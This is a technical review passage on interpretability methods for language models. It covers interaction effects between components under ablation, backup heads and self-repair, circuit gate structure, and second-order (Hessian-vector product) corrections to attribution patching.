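Several relations between two components produce the same interaction coefficient, and one relation can produce different coefficients under different kinds of ablation. A positive interaction therefore doesn't always mean that the components cooperate, nor a negative one that they duplicate each other.

### Logic gates as on/off tables

Five simple relations illustrate the problem. Two are the earlier cases of OR, where either component suffices, and AND, where both are necessary. In XOR, the metric is high when exactly one component is on. In the backup column, component 2 supplies the answer only when component 1 is off. In the last column, component 2 supplies the answer and component 1 blocks it.

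| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | OR | AND | XOR | 2 backs up 1 | 1 blocks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives each component's main effect, defined here as the metric with the component on minus the metric with it off. The interaction is the effect when the other components are intact minus the effect when they are all ablated.

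| Relation | Effects of 1 and 2, intact model | Effects of 1 and 2, all ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1 |
| XOR | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| 2 backs up 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| 1 blocks 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1 |

Three of the relations (OR, backup and blocking) have an interaction of −1. Main effects distinguish blocking from the other two, because switching component 1 off in the intact model raises the metric only under blocking. OR and backup have the same values in all four rows, so no index computed from on/off results can distinguish them.

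The OR and backup cases differ in what component 2 does while component 1 is working. In the OR case, component 2 also writes its answer, but the metric is already at its maximum. In the backup case, component 2 writes nothing until component 1 is ablated. A researcher can distinguish the two by ablating component 1 while holding component 2's activation at its value from the intact run. The metric then stays at 1 for OR and falls to 0 for a backup.

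Gating causes a similar ambiguity. If component 1 lets component 2's output through, the metric is $x_1x_2$, which is the AND table. Swapping the components changes nothing, so the table doesn't show which one is the gate.

OR becomes AND, and vice versa, if the researcher reverses the experiment so that "on" means the activation from the second prompt and the metric rewards the second prompt's answer. This reversal replaces each $x_i$ with $1-x_i$ and $F$ with $1-F$. Whether two heads look redundant or jointly necessary can therefore depend on which prompt the researcher treats as normal.

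Pair scores are even less informative when three components form an XOR. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) analyse a function that outputs whether three random bits contain an odd number of 1s. Ablation replaces a bit with a random one, so the output is random unless all three bits are intact. Shapley–Taylor gives every pair a score of 0 if it scores the triple separately, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼ or −¼, depending on the input. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one signed number can't represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together. For this function, the problem is scoring only pairs, since the triple's own coefficient of ±½ records the effect correctly.

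### Name movers and their backups

The best-known case of redundancy in a language model comes from the IOI task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced GPT-2 small's answer to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Three of them, the name movers, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues disabled these heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. The average logit difference fell by only 5%.

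Wang and colleagues then looked for heads whose direct effect on the logits, which excludes any influence that passes through other attention heads, had changed. Heads that had contributed only slightly before became the main contributors, and they named eight of these backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers, but the others are more varied, and one mostly copies the wrong name. Two other heads normally push against the correct name. Both now did so less, and one began to push for it. The overall drop was therefore small both because the backup heads contributed more and because these two heads opposed the correct name less.

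These changes in direct effect distinguish a backup from a plain OR. Later experiments measured the interaction itself. Gong and colleagues found excess damage when they ablated all eleven heads together, which is an interaction with the same sign as OR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured one backup head whose effect reverses, as in XOR, and their values give an interaction of −0.60 between that head and the main name movers.

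Wang and colleagues also checked whether their 26 heads included all the redundancy. They removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed random sets or whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Those sets mixed heads from several groups, so the redundancy in GPT-2 small doesn't neatly follow the division into roles.

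### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, caused the backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

They measured each layer in two ways on prompts that ask for a fact. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and later layers respond to the change. They used 15 alternative prompts to measure it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output may also disrupt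 later layers that rely on it.

In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's score, also reduced it less. These changes usually made up for only part of the ablation's effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads, several model families and text from the full training distribution. Self-repair was imperfect and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes more than replacing the lost effect. Averaging an interaction over many prompts can therefore hide large differences between them.

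Two mechanisms can compensate for removing a head without a spare copy of it. One is the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. If removing a head lowers that standard deviation, every remaining contribution is scaled up. Two heads that raise the same logit can therefore have a negative interaction even if their functions are unrelated. The other is Anti-Erasure, in which a small set of neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output stop doing so when the head is removed.

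In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter the inputs of roughly 3–10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads to change an answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for the altered ones, but left a detailed test for future work.

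### AND and OR structure in circuits

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for gates among edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. Edges into the same component form an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER, which sums their contributions.

How much of an OR gate noising misses depends on the search method. In a toy network, a gradient taken at the intact model found neither edge of an OR gate. A search that removed edges one at a time, without restoring them, found one of the two, and which one it found depended on the search order.

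Using only noising makes the discovered circuits depend more on the random seed. On IOI with 1,000 edges, Chen and colleagues ran a mask-learning method with different seeds. Two circuits found with noising alone differed by about 90 more edges on average than two found with both noising and denoising.

Running both noising and denoising also lets them sort the edges. Edges found only by noising count as AND, edges found only by denoising count as OR, and edges found by both count as ADDER. To check the labels on GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND, removing one edge changed them about as much as removing two. For OR, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER, removing two edges changed them much more than removing one. The single-edge results partly follow from how they sorted the edges,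 so the results from removing two edges are stronger evidence.

The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit has many more edges, ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the sizes equal. Even then, the share of each gate varies with the search method. One method gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, while the other two gave far fewer OR edges, so there is no reliable estimate yet of how common each gate is.

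On IOI, their AND gates mostly combined heads with different roles, and their OR gates almost always combined heads with the same role. Aghilar and colleagues' experiment is only a partial check on this result because they ablated heads instead of edges. They took ten heads from the IOI circuit and ran all 1,024 on/off settings with mean ablation. For each pair, they recorded the largest positive interaction in any background, which they call synergy, and the largest negative one, which they call redundancy. They then repeated the analysis with 26 heads.

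The table gives averages by role, in units of logit difference. Duplicate-token heads detect a repeated name, and previous-token and induction heads detect it in another way. S-inhibition heads use these signals to stop the name-mover heads from attending to the repeated name.

| Roles in the pair | 10 heads: positive, negative | 26 heads: positive, negative |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.27, −0.17 | 0.20, −0.24 |
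| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.20, −0.04 | 0.15, −0.16 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.00, −0.23 | 0.20, −0.24 |
| Previous-token and induction | 0.28, 0.00 | 0.16, −0.06 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.38, 0.00 | 0.48, −0.05 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.27, 0.00 | 0.20, −0.15 |
| S-inhibition and name mover | 0.20, −0.17 | 0.42, −0.11 |

Heads with the same role don't look clearly redundant here. Their positive interactions are larger in the ten-head analysis, and their negative interactions are slightly larger in the 26-head analysis. But each score is the most extreme value over many backgrounds (256 in the ten-head analysis), so an interaction of that size may not occur in the intact model. Noise also tends to inflate extreme values.

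Papers use the word "redundancy" to mean different things. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 5.8, while the separate effects summed to 7.6. The paper calls this redundancy because the effects overlap. In the gate tables, a joint effect smaller than the sum indicates AND, whereas spare copies would produce a joint effect larger than the sum. The other models showed much smaller discrepancies, which the paper does not interpret without replication.

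### Interaction and composition

Two components can also interact under ablation because one takes the other's output as input, a relation called composition, as in the earlier copying example. Suppose component $i$ outputs 2, component $j$ multiplies that by 3, and the metric is $j$'s output, 6. A researcher can remove the two outputs by overwriting them with 0, or can instead add fixed shifts of −2 to $i$'s output and −6 to $j$'s, each of which would bring that output to 0 if applied alone.

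| $i$ | $j$ | Metric, overwriting with 0 | Metric, fixed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 6 | 6 |
| changed | normal | 0 | 0 |
| normal | changed | 0 | 0 |
| changed | changed | 0 | −6 |
| **Interaction** | | **6** | **0** |

Whether a linear chain counts as interacting depends only on the intervention rule. Single ablations don't reveal this dependence, because their results are exactly the same under each rule.

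The overwriting rule mixes composition with genuine non-linearity. The shift rule avoids this, but shifting both components drives $j$'s output to −6, a value it doesn't take normally or when only one component is ablated.

If every step in a network is linear, the overwriting interaction equals the part of $i$'s effect that passes through $j$, because overwriting $j$ cuts that route and leaves the others open. In the chain, all of $i$'s effect passes through $j$, so the interaction equals $i$'s full main effect of 6.

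The part that passes through $j$ can also be negative. Suppose $i$ adds 1 directly to the metric, while $j$ reads $i$'s output and subtracts 0.4 of it. The metric is 0.6 with both on, 1 with only $i$ on, and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is −0.4. This is the erasure pattern from the self-repair studies, since $i$'s direct effect of 1 exceeds its total effect of 0.6. The negative sign doesn't indicate redundancy here, because $j$ cancels part of $i$'s effect and cannot replace $i$.

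The positive interactions in the IOI table could come from composition, where one head feeds another, rather than from gating. Wang and colleagues found that previous-token heads feed induction heads, that induction and duplicate-token heads feed S-inhibition heads, and that S-inhibition heads feed name movers. All four connections have larger positive than negative interactions in both analyses. Duplicate-token and induction heads supply the same signal in parallel, and their negative interactions are larger than their positive ones in both analyses. Repeating the experiment with fixed shifts would help to separate the two explanations.

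### Reading pairwise terms from the architecture

Some pairwise terms can be read from the network's formulas, without ablation. An attention head sets its attention weights by computing a score between a query position and each possible source position, called a key. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions, the score before the softmax is $x_q^\top W x_k$, where $W$ is a fixed matrix. This score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in $x_q$ and $x_k$ separately.

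Kamath and colleagues use this to compute what they call QK attributions. They write each residual stream as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, plus a bias and a remainder that the features fail to explain. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and direction $u_s$ on the query side, and feature $t$ has activation $b_t$ and direction $v_t$ on the key side, the score contains the term

$$a_s\, b_t\; u_s^\top W v_t .$$

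The products for the feature pairs, plus the bias and remainder terms, add up exactly to the score. With a switch on each feature, a pair's product is also its interaction coefficient in the score. This coefficient is the same at every reference point, and there are no triple interactions, so a local derivative and a full ablation give the same result, which they usually don't.

In one case study, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads had a positive term between "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side, and other heads had a negative one. The signs reversed when "red" replaced "yellow". They then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the query inputs of these heads, and the answer changed from yes to no. This supports a causal role for the pair, which the decomposition alone could not establish.

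The exactness applies to the score, not to the model's answer. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a term that raises every position's score equally doesn't change where the head attends. A head can also attend strongly to a position and copy nothing useful from it. To connect scores to the output, the method separately calculates how much each head carries from one feature to the next.

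If the model normalises the residual stream before computing the score, the method also approximates that step as linear. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use to encode word order, make $W$ depend on the positions. The unexplained remainder can also hide important inputs, as happened when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model recognised the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

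*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) applies the same idea to whole components with a method called Unpack. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, so each of them contributes separately to a later head's attention scores. Unpack holds the query fixed, computes one component's contribution at every source position, and uses the standard deviation of these contributions as the strength of the connection. Contributions of 5, 5 and 5 give a strength of 0, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, while contributions of 0, 0 and 6 give a strength of 2.8. For a later MLP, the strength is the length of the vector of changes that the component makes to the neurons' inputs.

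All of this takes one forward pass, with no gradients or interventions. The results measure composition, although the paper calls them interaction strengths. In the linear chain, $i$ has a strong connection to $j$ even though the shift interaction is zero. Two redundant heads in the same layer have no connection, but their ablation interaction is −1.

Unpack also traces credit backwards from any component through its queries, keys and values. On IOI, it recovered the main connections that Wang and colleagues had described. For instance, S-inhibition heads were among the 100 strongest inputs to name movers' queries in every trace, with a median rank of 1. But that ranking included only the route already known to matter, and without this filter their median rank was 4. The paper also acknowledges that components can accumulate credit just because many paths pass through them.

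The paper also compares connection strengths with the damage from removing a component's output from later layers' inputs, in models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the two had an average rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention. These correlations are good evidence about a component's total influence but weaker evidence about any particular pair, because the strengths were summed over all its receivers.

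Because Unpack describes only the run that took place, it can't predict how other components would respond to an ablation. A backup head that writes little in the intact model gets little credit for the answer, no matter how much it would contribute if the name movers were ablated.

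## Computing second derivatives inside language models

The attention score is unusual because an analyst can read its pairwise terms from a formula. To get the interaction coefficients for a metric at the end of the network, the analyst must differentiate the whole computation twice. The standard tool is the Hessian-vector product (HVP), which multiplies the Hessian by a chosen vector without building the full matrix.

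### The Hessian-vector product

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network and compute the metric $F$.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient $g$, and keep a record of that calculation so that it can itself be differentiated.
3. Choose a vector $v$, multiply it by $g$ entry by entry and sum, which gives one number, $g \cdot v$.
4. Backpropagate again, this time from $g \cdot v$. The result is $Hv$.

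The last step works because the derivative of $g \cdot v$ with respect to $x_j$ is $\sum_i v_i\, \partial^2 F/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, which is entry $j$ of $Hv$.

Suppose $F = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3^2$, with all three switches on ($x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$). The slopes are $x_2$, $x_1 + x_3^2$ and $2x_2x_3$. The vector $(0,1,0)$ selects the second slope, $x_1 + x_3^2$, whose gradient at this point is $(1, 0, 2)$. Component 2 therefore has an interaction coefficient of $1$ with component 1 and an interaction coefficient of $2$ with component 3, and the second derivative with respect to $x_2$ alone is $0$.

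In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, a 2024 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues explain that a Hessian-vector product should take about as much computation as four evaluations of the function, or two gradients. In their tests, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient with the software library JAX, and four to five times as long with PyTorch on two of three networks. Zhang and Wang, who also used PyTorch, measured 2.8 to 2.9 times the running time of attribution patching on three language models.

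The more common objection to computing second derivatives is memory use. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) rules out higher-order gradients because they need too much memory and computation. This is true of the full Hessian. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 1,024 attention heads output 131,072 numbers at each position, so the Hessian with respect to these outputs has 17 billion entries for a single position.

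A Hessian-vector product needs far less memory than the full Hessian. The four-step version must store intermediate values from both the forward pass and the gradient calculation. Another version carries $v$ forward through the gradient calculation, and Dagréou and colleagues note that it only needs to store the values from the forward pass. Zhang and Wang used the four-step version on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and no experiment needed more than one GPU, although their prompts were short.

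### All pairs from one product per component

With one switch per component, the vector that is 1 for component $i$ and 0 elsewhere gives row $i$ of the interaction matrix, which contains the coefficients for $i$ with every other component. Repeating this for each component gives all the pairs. For Llama's 1,024 heads, the full matrix has about a million entries and is easy to store.

| For 1,024 heads | Coefficients | Joint ablations | Repeated differentiation |
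|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 523,776 | 523,776 | 1,024 passes |
| Triples | 178,433,024 | 178,433,024 | at most 523,776 passes |

The same method gives the last entry. Differentiating one pair's coefficient with respect to every other component takes a single pass and gives the third derivatives for all triples that contain that pair.

A researcher can measure the interactions between $n$ components with $n$ Hessian-vector products, because each product returns $n$ coefficients. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take on the order of $n^2$ products, but only the number of coefficients grows that fast. A researcher who cares about only 20 heads needs 20 products, which also give those heads' interactions with all the others.

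Differentiation saves less time than the table suggests. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues timed sequential products at 0.13 seconds each and batched ablations at 0.009 seconds each. At those speeds, 1,024 products take a little over two minutes per prompt and half a million joint ablations take well over an hour, so differentiation is about 35 times faster, not 512 times. The two methods also measure different quantities, since the products give coefficients at one reference point and the ablations give finite interactions.

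The result also depends on how the code implements the switches. The product includes the composition term if a switch overwrites the activation, but not if it adds a fixed shift.

### Correcting a single component's effect

The main use of HVPs on language-model components so far has been to correct attribution patching, which requires only the diagonal of the matrix. Zhang and Wang start from the error for one component. Let $\Delta$ be the effect measured by activation patching, $\hat\Delta$ the gradient estimate, $\delta$ the change in the activation, and $H$ the Hessian with respect to that component's activation alone. Then

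$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L\,\|\delta\|^3}{6},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path of the patch. One HVP gives $H\delta$, and multiplying by $\delta$ again gives the quadratic term. Adding half of it to $\hat\Delta$ leaves only the cubic remainder $\Phi$.

Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ by computing the product at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of head–prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

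For large patches, they divide the path into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\, g_k \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H_k\,\delta \right],$$

where $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and Hessian after $k$ steps. Each step's remainder shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$, and there are $K$ of them, so the bound on the total is $L\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$. Doubling the number of steps doubles the cost and divides the bound by four.

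They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects across heads. The table compares the gradient alone, the correction with one step and with five steps, and Integrated Gradients applied to one head at a time with ten points. "Facts" is the task of completing factual sentences in which a random token has replaced one word.

| Error on the top five heads (%) | Gradient | One step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients |
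|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

The correction works very well on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, but it removes only a small part of the error on factual completion. Zhang and Wang did not run Integrated Gradients on Llama because they estimated that each task would take about 25 GPU-days.

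On Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that move the activation too far for a second-order expansion to hold. The same failure occurs with a metric equal to $1 - e^{-4t}$, where $t$ is the fraction of the patch applied. This metric rises steeply and then levels off, and the full patch changes it by 0.98. The gradient estimate is the initial slope, 4. The second derivative is −16, and the correction adds half of it, giving −4, which is further from the true value and has the wrong sign. Splitting the patch into five steps gives 0.86, and ten steps give 0.95, because each step uses the slope and curvature at its own starting point.

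Extra steps do not fully solve the problem in Pythia, however. The error is still 18.03% with five steps, and Integrated Gradients is no better with 35 points (18.47%) than with ten. Averaging the slope along a head's own path should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. An error that stays near 18% therefore suggests either that the slope changes very abruptly along the path or that the derivatives and the reference measurements measure different things, which better curvature estimates can't fix. The factual task on Gemma shows a similar pattern, with two methods both stopping at an error of about 40.6%.

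Better estimates of effect size also did little to improve the overall ranking of heads in GPT-2 small on IOI. The rank correlation with the true ordering of all 144 heads was 0.568 before the one-step correction and 0.567 after it, though overlap with the true top ten rose from 80% to 90%.

### A score for unreliable estimates

The same quadratic term can flag estimates that need checking. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is

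$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

the size of the correction relative to the estimate. Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate.

For example, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has a true effect on IOI of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Dividing the change by the original estimate gives a score of $0.230/0.174 = 1.32$, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3.

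Zhang and Wang tested how well the score identified estimates that were off by more than 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for random scores. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

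They also report AUCs above 0.97 for every model they evaluated, after sorting components into quarters by the size of the patch or the true effect and leaving out the smallest quarter. This is compatible with the overall 0.70, because a score can separate good from bad estimates within each quarter while the best threshold differs between quarters. But the 0.70 applies to a researcher who screens a whole model with one threshold. Researchers also can't sort by true effect in practice, because that requires the measurements the score is meant to avoid.

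Zhang and Wang recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. On GPT-2 IOI, with a threshold of 0.1, this captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the reported computation. But computing the score $\tilde R$ requires $\delta^\top H \delta$, which already gives the one-step correction. Selecting components therefore saves computation only if a more compute-intensive method, such as the five-step version or an exact measurement, is then applied to the flagged ones.

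### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang reject correcting a neuron using only the curvature of its activation function, although this would take less computation, because local and network-level curvature differ by a factor of 2 to 66 and are almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

This comparison is weaker than it appears. If a neuron turns its input $z$ into an output $h = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

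$$\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial z^2} = f'(z)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial h^2} + f''(z)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}.$$

The first term is the curvature of everything downstream, and the second is the local contribution. Zhang and Wang's local correction, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$, omits the slope $\partial F/\partial h$. That slope varies between neurons and can be negative, so omitting it could be enough to remove the correlation.

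Their other results suggest that local curvature matters a good deal for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neurons patched just before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons patched just after it. Only the activation function lies between those two points. The HVP correction reduced the first error by 67% and the second by 7%. Researchers can therefore avoid most of the error for neurons by patching after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do. Attention heads have no activation function at their output, so their curvature has to come from later layers.

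### The correction leaves out interactions

Zhang and Wang's correction makes the estimated effect of one component more accurate but does not measure how that component interacts with others. Their guarantees assume separate patches and leave out the off-diagonal terms.

In the earlier example $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, the diagonal second derivatives are zero, so both components still score zero at the intact model after the correction. These scores are exact for single ablations, but they don't capture the interaction of −1, which a row of the Hessian would include.

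One shortcut blurs this distinction. To save time, Zhang and Wang describe applying a single HVP to the changes in all the components at once and reading off each component's part. But that part is

$$\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j ,$$

where $H$ now covers all the components. It contains the component's own curvature and also its interactions with every other component. Half of this quantity, summed over components, is the second-order term for patching them all together, with each interaction split equally between its two members. That could be a useful score for a joint patch, but it is the wrong correction for a single one.

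The off-diagonal terms can be large. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues divided the combined size of each head's interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the head's own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 with 32 heads to 77.2 with all 1,152. Since each head then has 1,151 partners, a typical interaction is about 2.3 times as large as the head's own curvature. This is some of the most direct evidence that off-diagonal terms matter in a language model, although it describes small changes around the intact model.

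One way around the problem is to give each component a random $+1$ or $-1$ in $v$, so that the interaction terms average to zero over many draws and the component's own curvature remains. But with a ratio of 77.2, it takes about 6,000 products for the noise to fall to the size of the curvature, whereas 1,152 products give every entry exactly. Zhang and colleagues use random signs only to learn patterns over many prompts.

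### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues correct attribution patching with AtP\*, a method that targets two cases where a component with a large effect gets a small score.

The first involves the queries and keys that determine where a head attends. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in a query has little effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might redirect its attention completely. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

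The second is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 directly, and a later layer responds by lowering it by 0.9. The true effect is 0.1, but if the gradient overestimates the response as −1, the score is 0. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. When the responding layer is blocked, the score is the component's direct contribution of 1.

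On models of up to 12 billion parameters, AtP\* found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives in most single-prompt tests. Kramár and colleagues judged it by how well it ranked components, since they expected users to measure the top candidates exactly. They didn't test whether its scores match the sizes of the effects, and averaging absolute values discards the sign. To check for missed components, they patched random sets of the remaining ones. This check assumes that effects within a set roughly add up, which wouldn't hold if the components interacted strongly.

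Zhang and Wang compared AtP\* with their own correction on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, the relative error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with AtP\* and to 1.0% with one Hessian-vector product (HVP) step. For neurons patched before the activation function, it fell from 35.2% to 33.8% with AtP\* and to 11.7% with one HVP step.

### GIM

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to capture joint effects. The method starts from a form of redundancy in attention. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. Removing either attention score shifts the weight to the other position and leaves the output unchanged, but removing both sends the weight elsewhere and changes the output. The gradient with respect to each score is also near zero, because extra weight on one position is taken from an equally useful one. Edin and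 colleagues found cases like this in every input they tested.

GIM changes the backward pass in three ways:

- **Softmax.** It computes the gradient as if attention were spread more evenly. Positions with different information then receive some weight, and the gradient no longer vanishes.
- **LayerNorm.** It treats the divisor as fixed, which removes the compensation that occurs when other contributions are scaled up.
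- **Products.** It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that may both depend on the same component.

For the last change, they give the example of a query $4X$ and a key $5X$ with $X = 3$. The attention score is $20X^2 = 180$, so setting $X$ to 0 lowers it by 180, but multiplying the slope by the distance gives an estimate of $120 \cdot 3 = 360$. Halving corrects the estimate. Zhang and Wang's second-order term would also correct it, since $\tfrac12 \cdot 40 \cdot 3^2 = 180$ is exactly the overestimate.

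GIM does badly when its estimates are compared with the results of single-head patching. Its error on the top five heads in GPT-2 IOI was 54.71%, three times that of the plain gradient, and it was significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. This is partly because GIM aims to credit each head with part of the effect it has jointly with other heads. A head with a perfect backup has a true individual effect of zero, so any credit GIM gives it for the joint effect counts as error.

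The order reverses in tests of whole circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked connections and measures how much of the model's performance they recover over a range of circuit sizes. Of the six combinations of model and task that both papers report, GIM scored higher than the five-step HVP correction in five and tied in the sixth. For example, it scored 2.47 against 1.33 on multiple-choice questions with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The scores come from separate tests, but the two papers' results for a shared baseline nearly agree in five of the six cases. The comparison suggests that estimating individual effects accurately is not the best way to find which parts work together.

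Still, GIM gives each connection one number and doesn't identify what that connection interacts with. It also assumes that any change affects all the interacting attention scores at once, an assumption that Edin and colleagues themselves call naive.

### Integrated Hessians as a correction

Zhang and Wang also tried using Integrated Hessians to correct single effects. Five-step HVP was more accurate on all nine tasks where they compared the two. On GPT-2 IOI, for example, its error was 2.97%, compared with 10.15% for Integrated Hessians. They explain that Integrated Hessians gives $\delta^\top H\delta$ a coefficient of ¼, but the Taylor expansion needs ½.

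That explanation applies more to their version of the method than to Integrated Hessians itself. The diagonal score in Integrated Hessians has two parts, one from second derivatives and one from slopes averaged along the path. If the Hessian is constant, the second derivatives contribute $\tfrac14\delta^\top H\delta$ and the difference between the average and initial slopes contributes another $\tfrac14\delta^\top H\delta$, which makes the full score exact. This also follows from the rule, set out by Butler and colleagues, that second-order scores sum to first-order ones. When only one component moves, the sum has a single term, which must equal the component's whole effect. The score therefore omits $\tfrac14\delta^\top H\delta$ only if the slope is held at its starting value.

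### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. Its main form uses no second derivatives.

On a single prompt, the method makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It uses the first 64 on a sample of neurons with large, medium and small estimates. It then adds the median error in this sample to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron, and uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. Compared with using the same amount of time to exactly measure the neurons with the largest estimates, the method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, by 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

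The table compares methods on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Measuring only the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| HVP on 256 neurons, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| HVP on 256 neurons, five steps | 1.31% | 169.2 |
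| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

Five-step Hessian-vector products (HVPs) took longer for 256 neurons than exact measurement by ablation did for all 14,336, because ablations run efficiently in batches and the HVPs ran separately. The HVP corrections also left the estimates for the other 14,080 neurons unchanged, which limited how much they could reduce the total error. Exact measurement is therefore a serious alternative to second derivatives for neurons in a single layer.

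Guided-AP can also correct errors that recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts per task, recorded each head's average error, and used it to correct that head's average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models. Averaging the measured effects without the gradient estimates was 6 to 15 times less accurate. They project that the correction saves more computation than its measurements require after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

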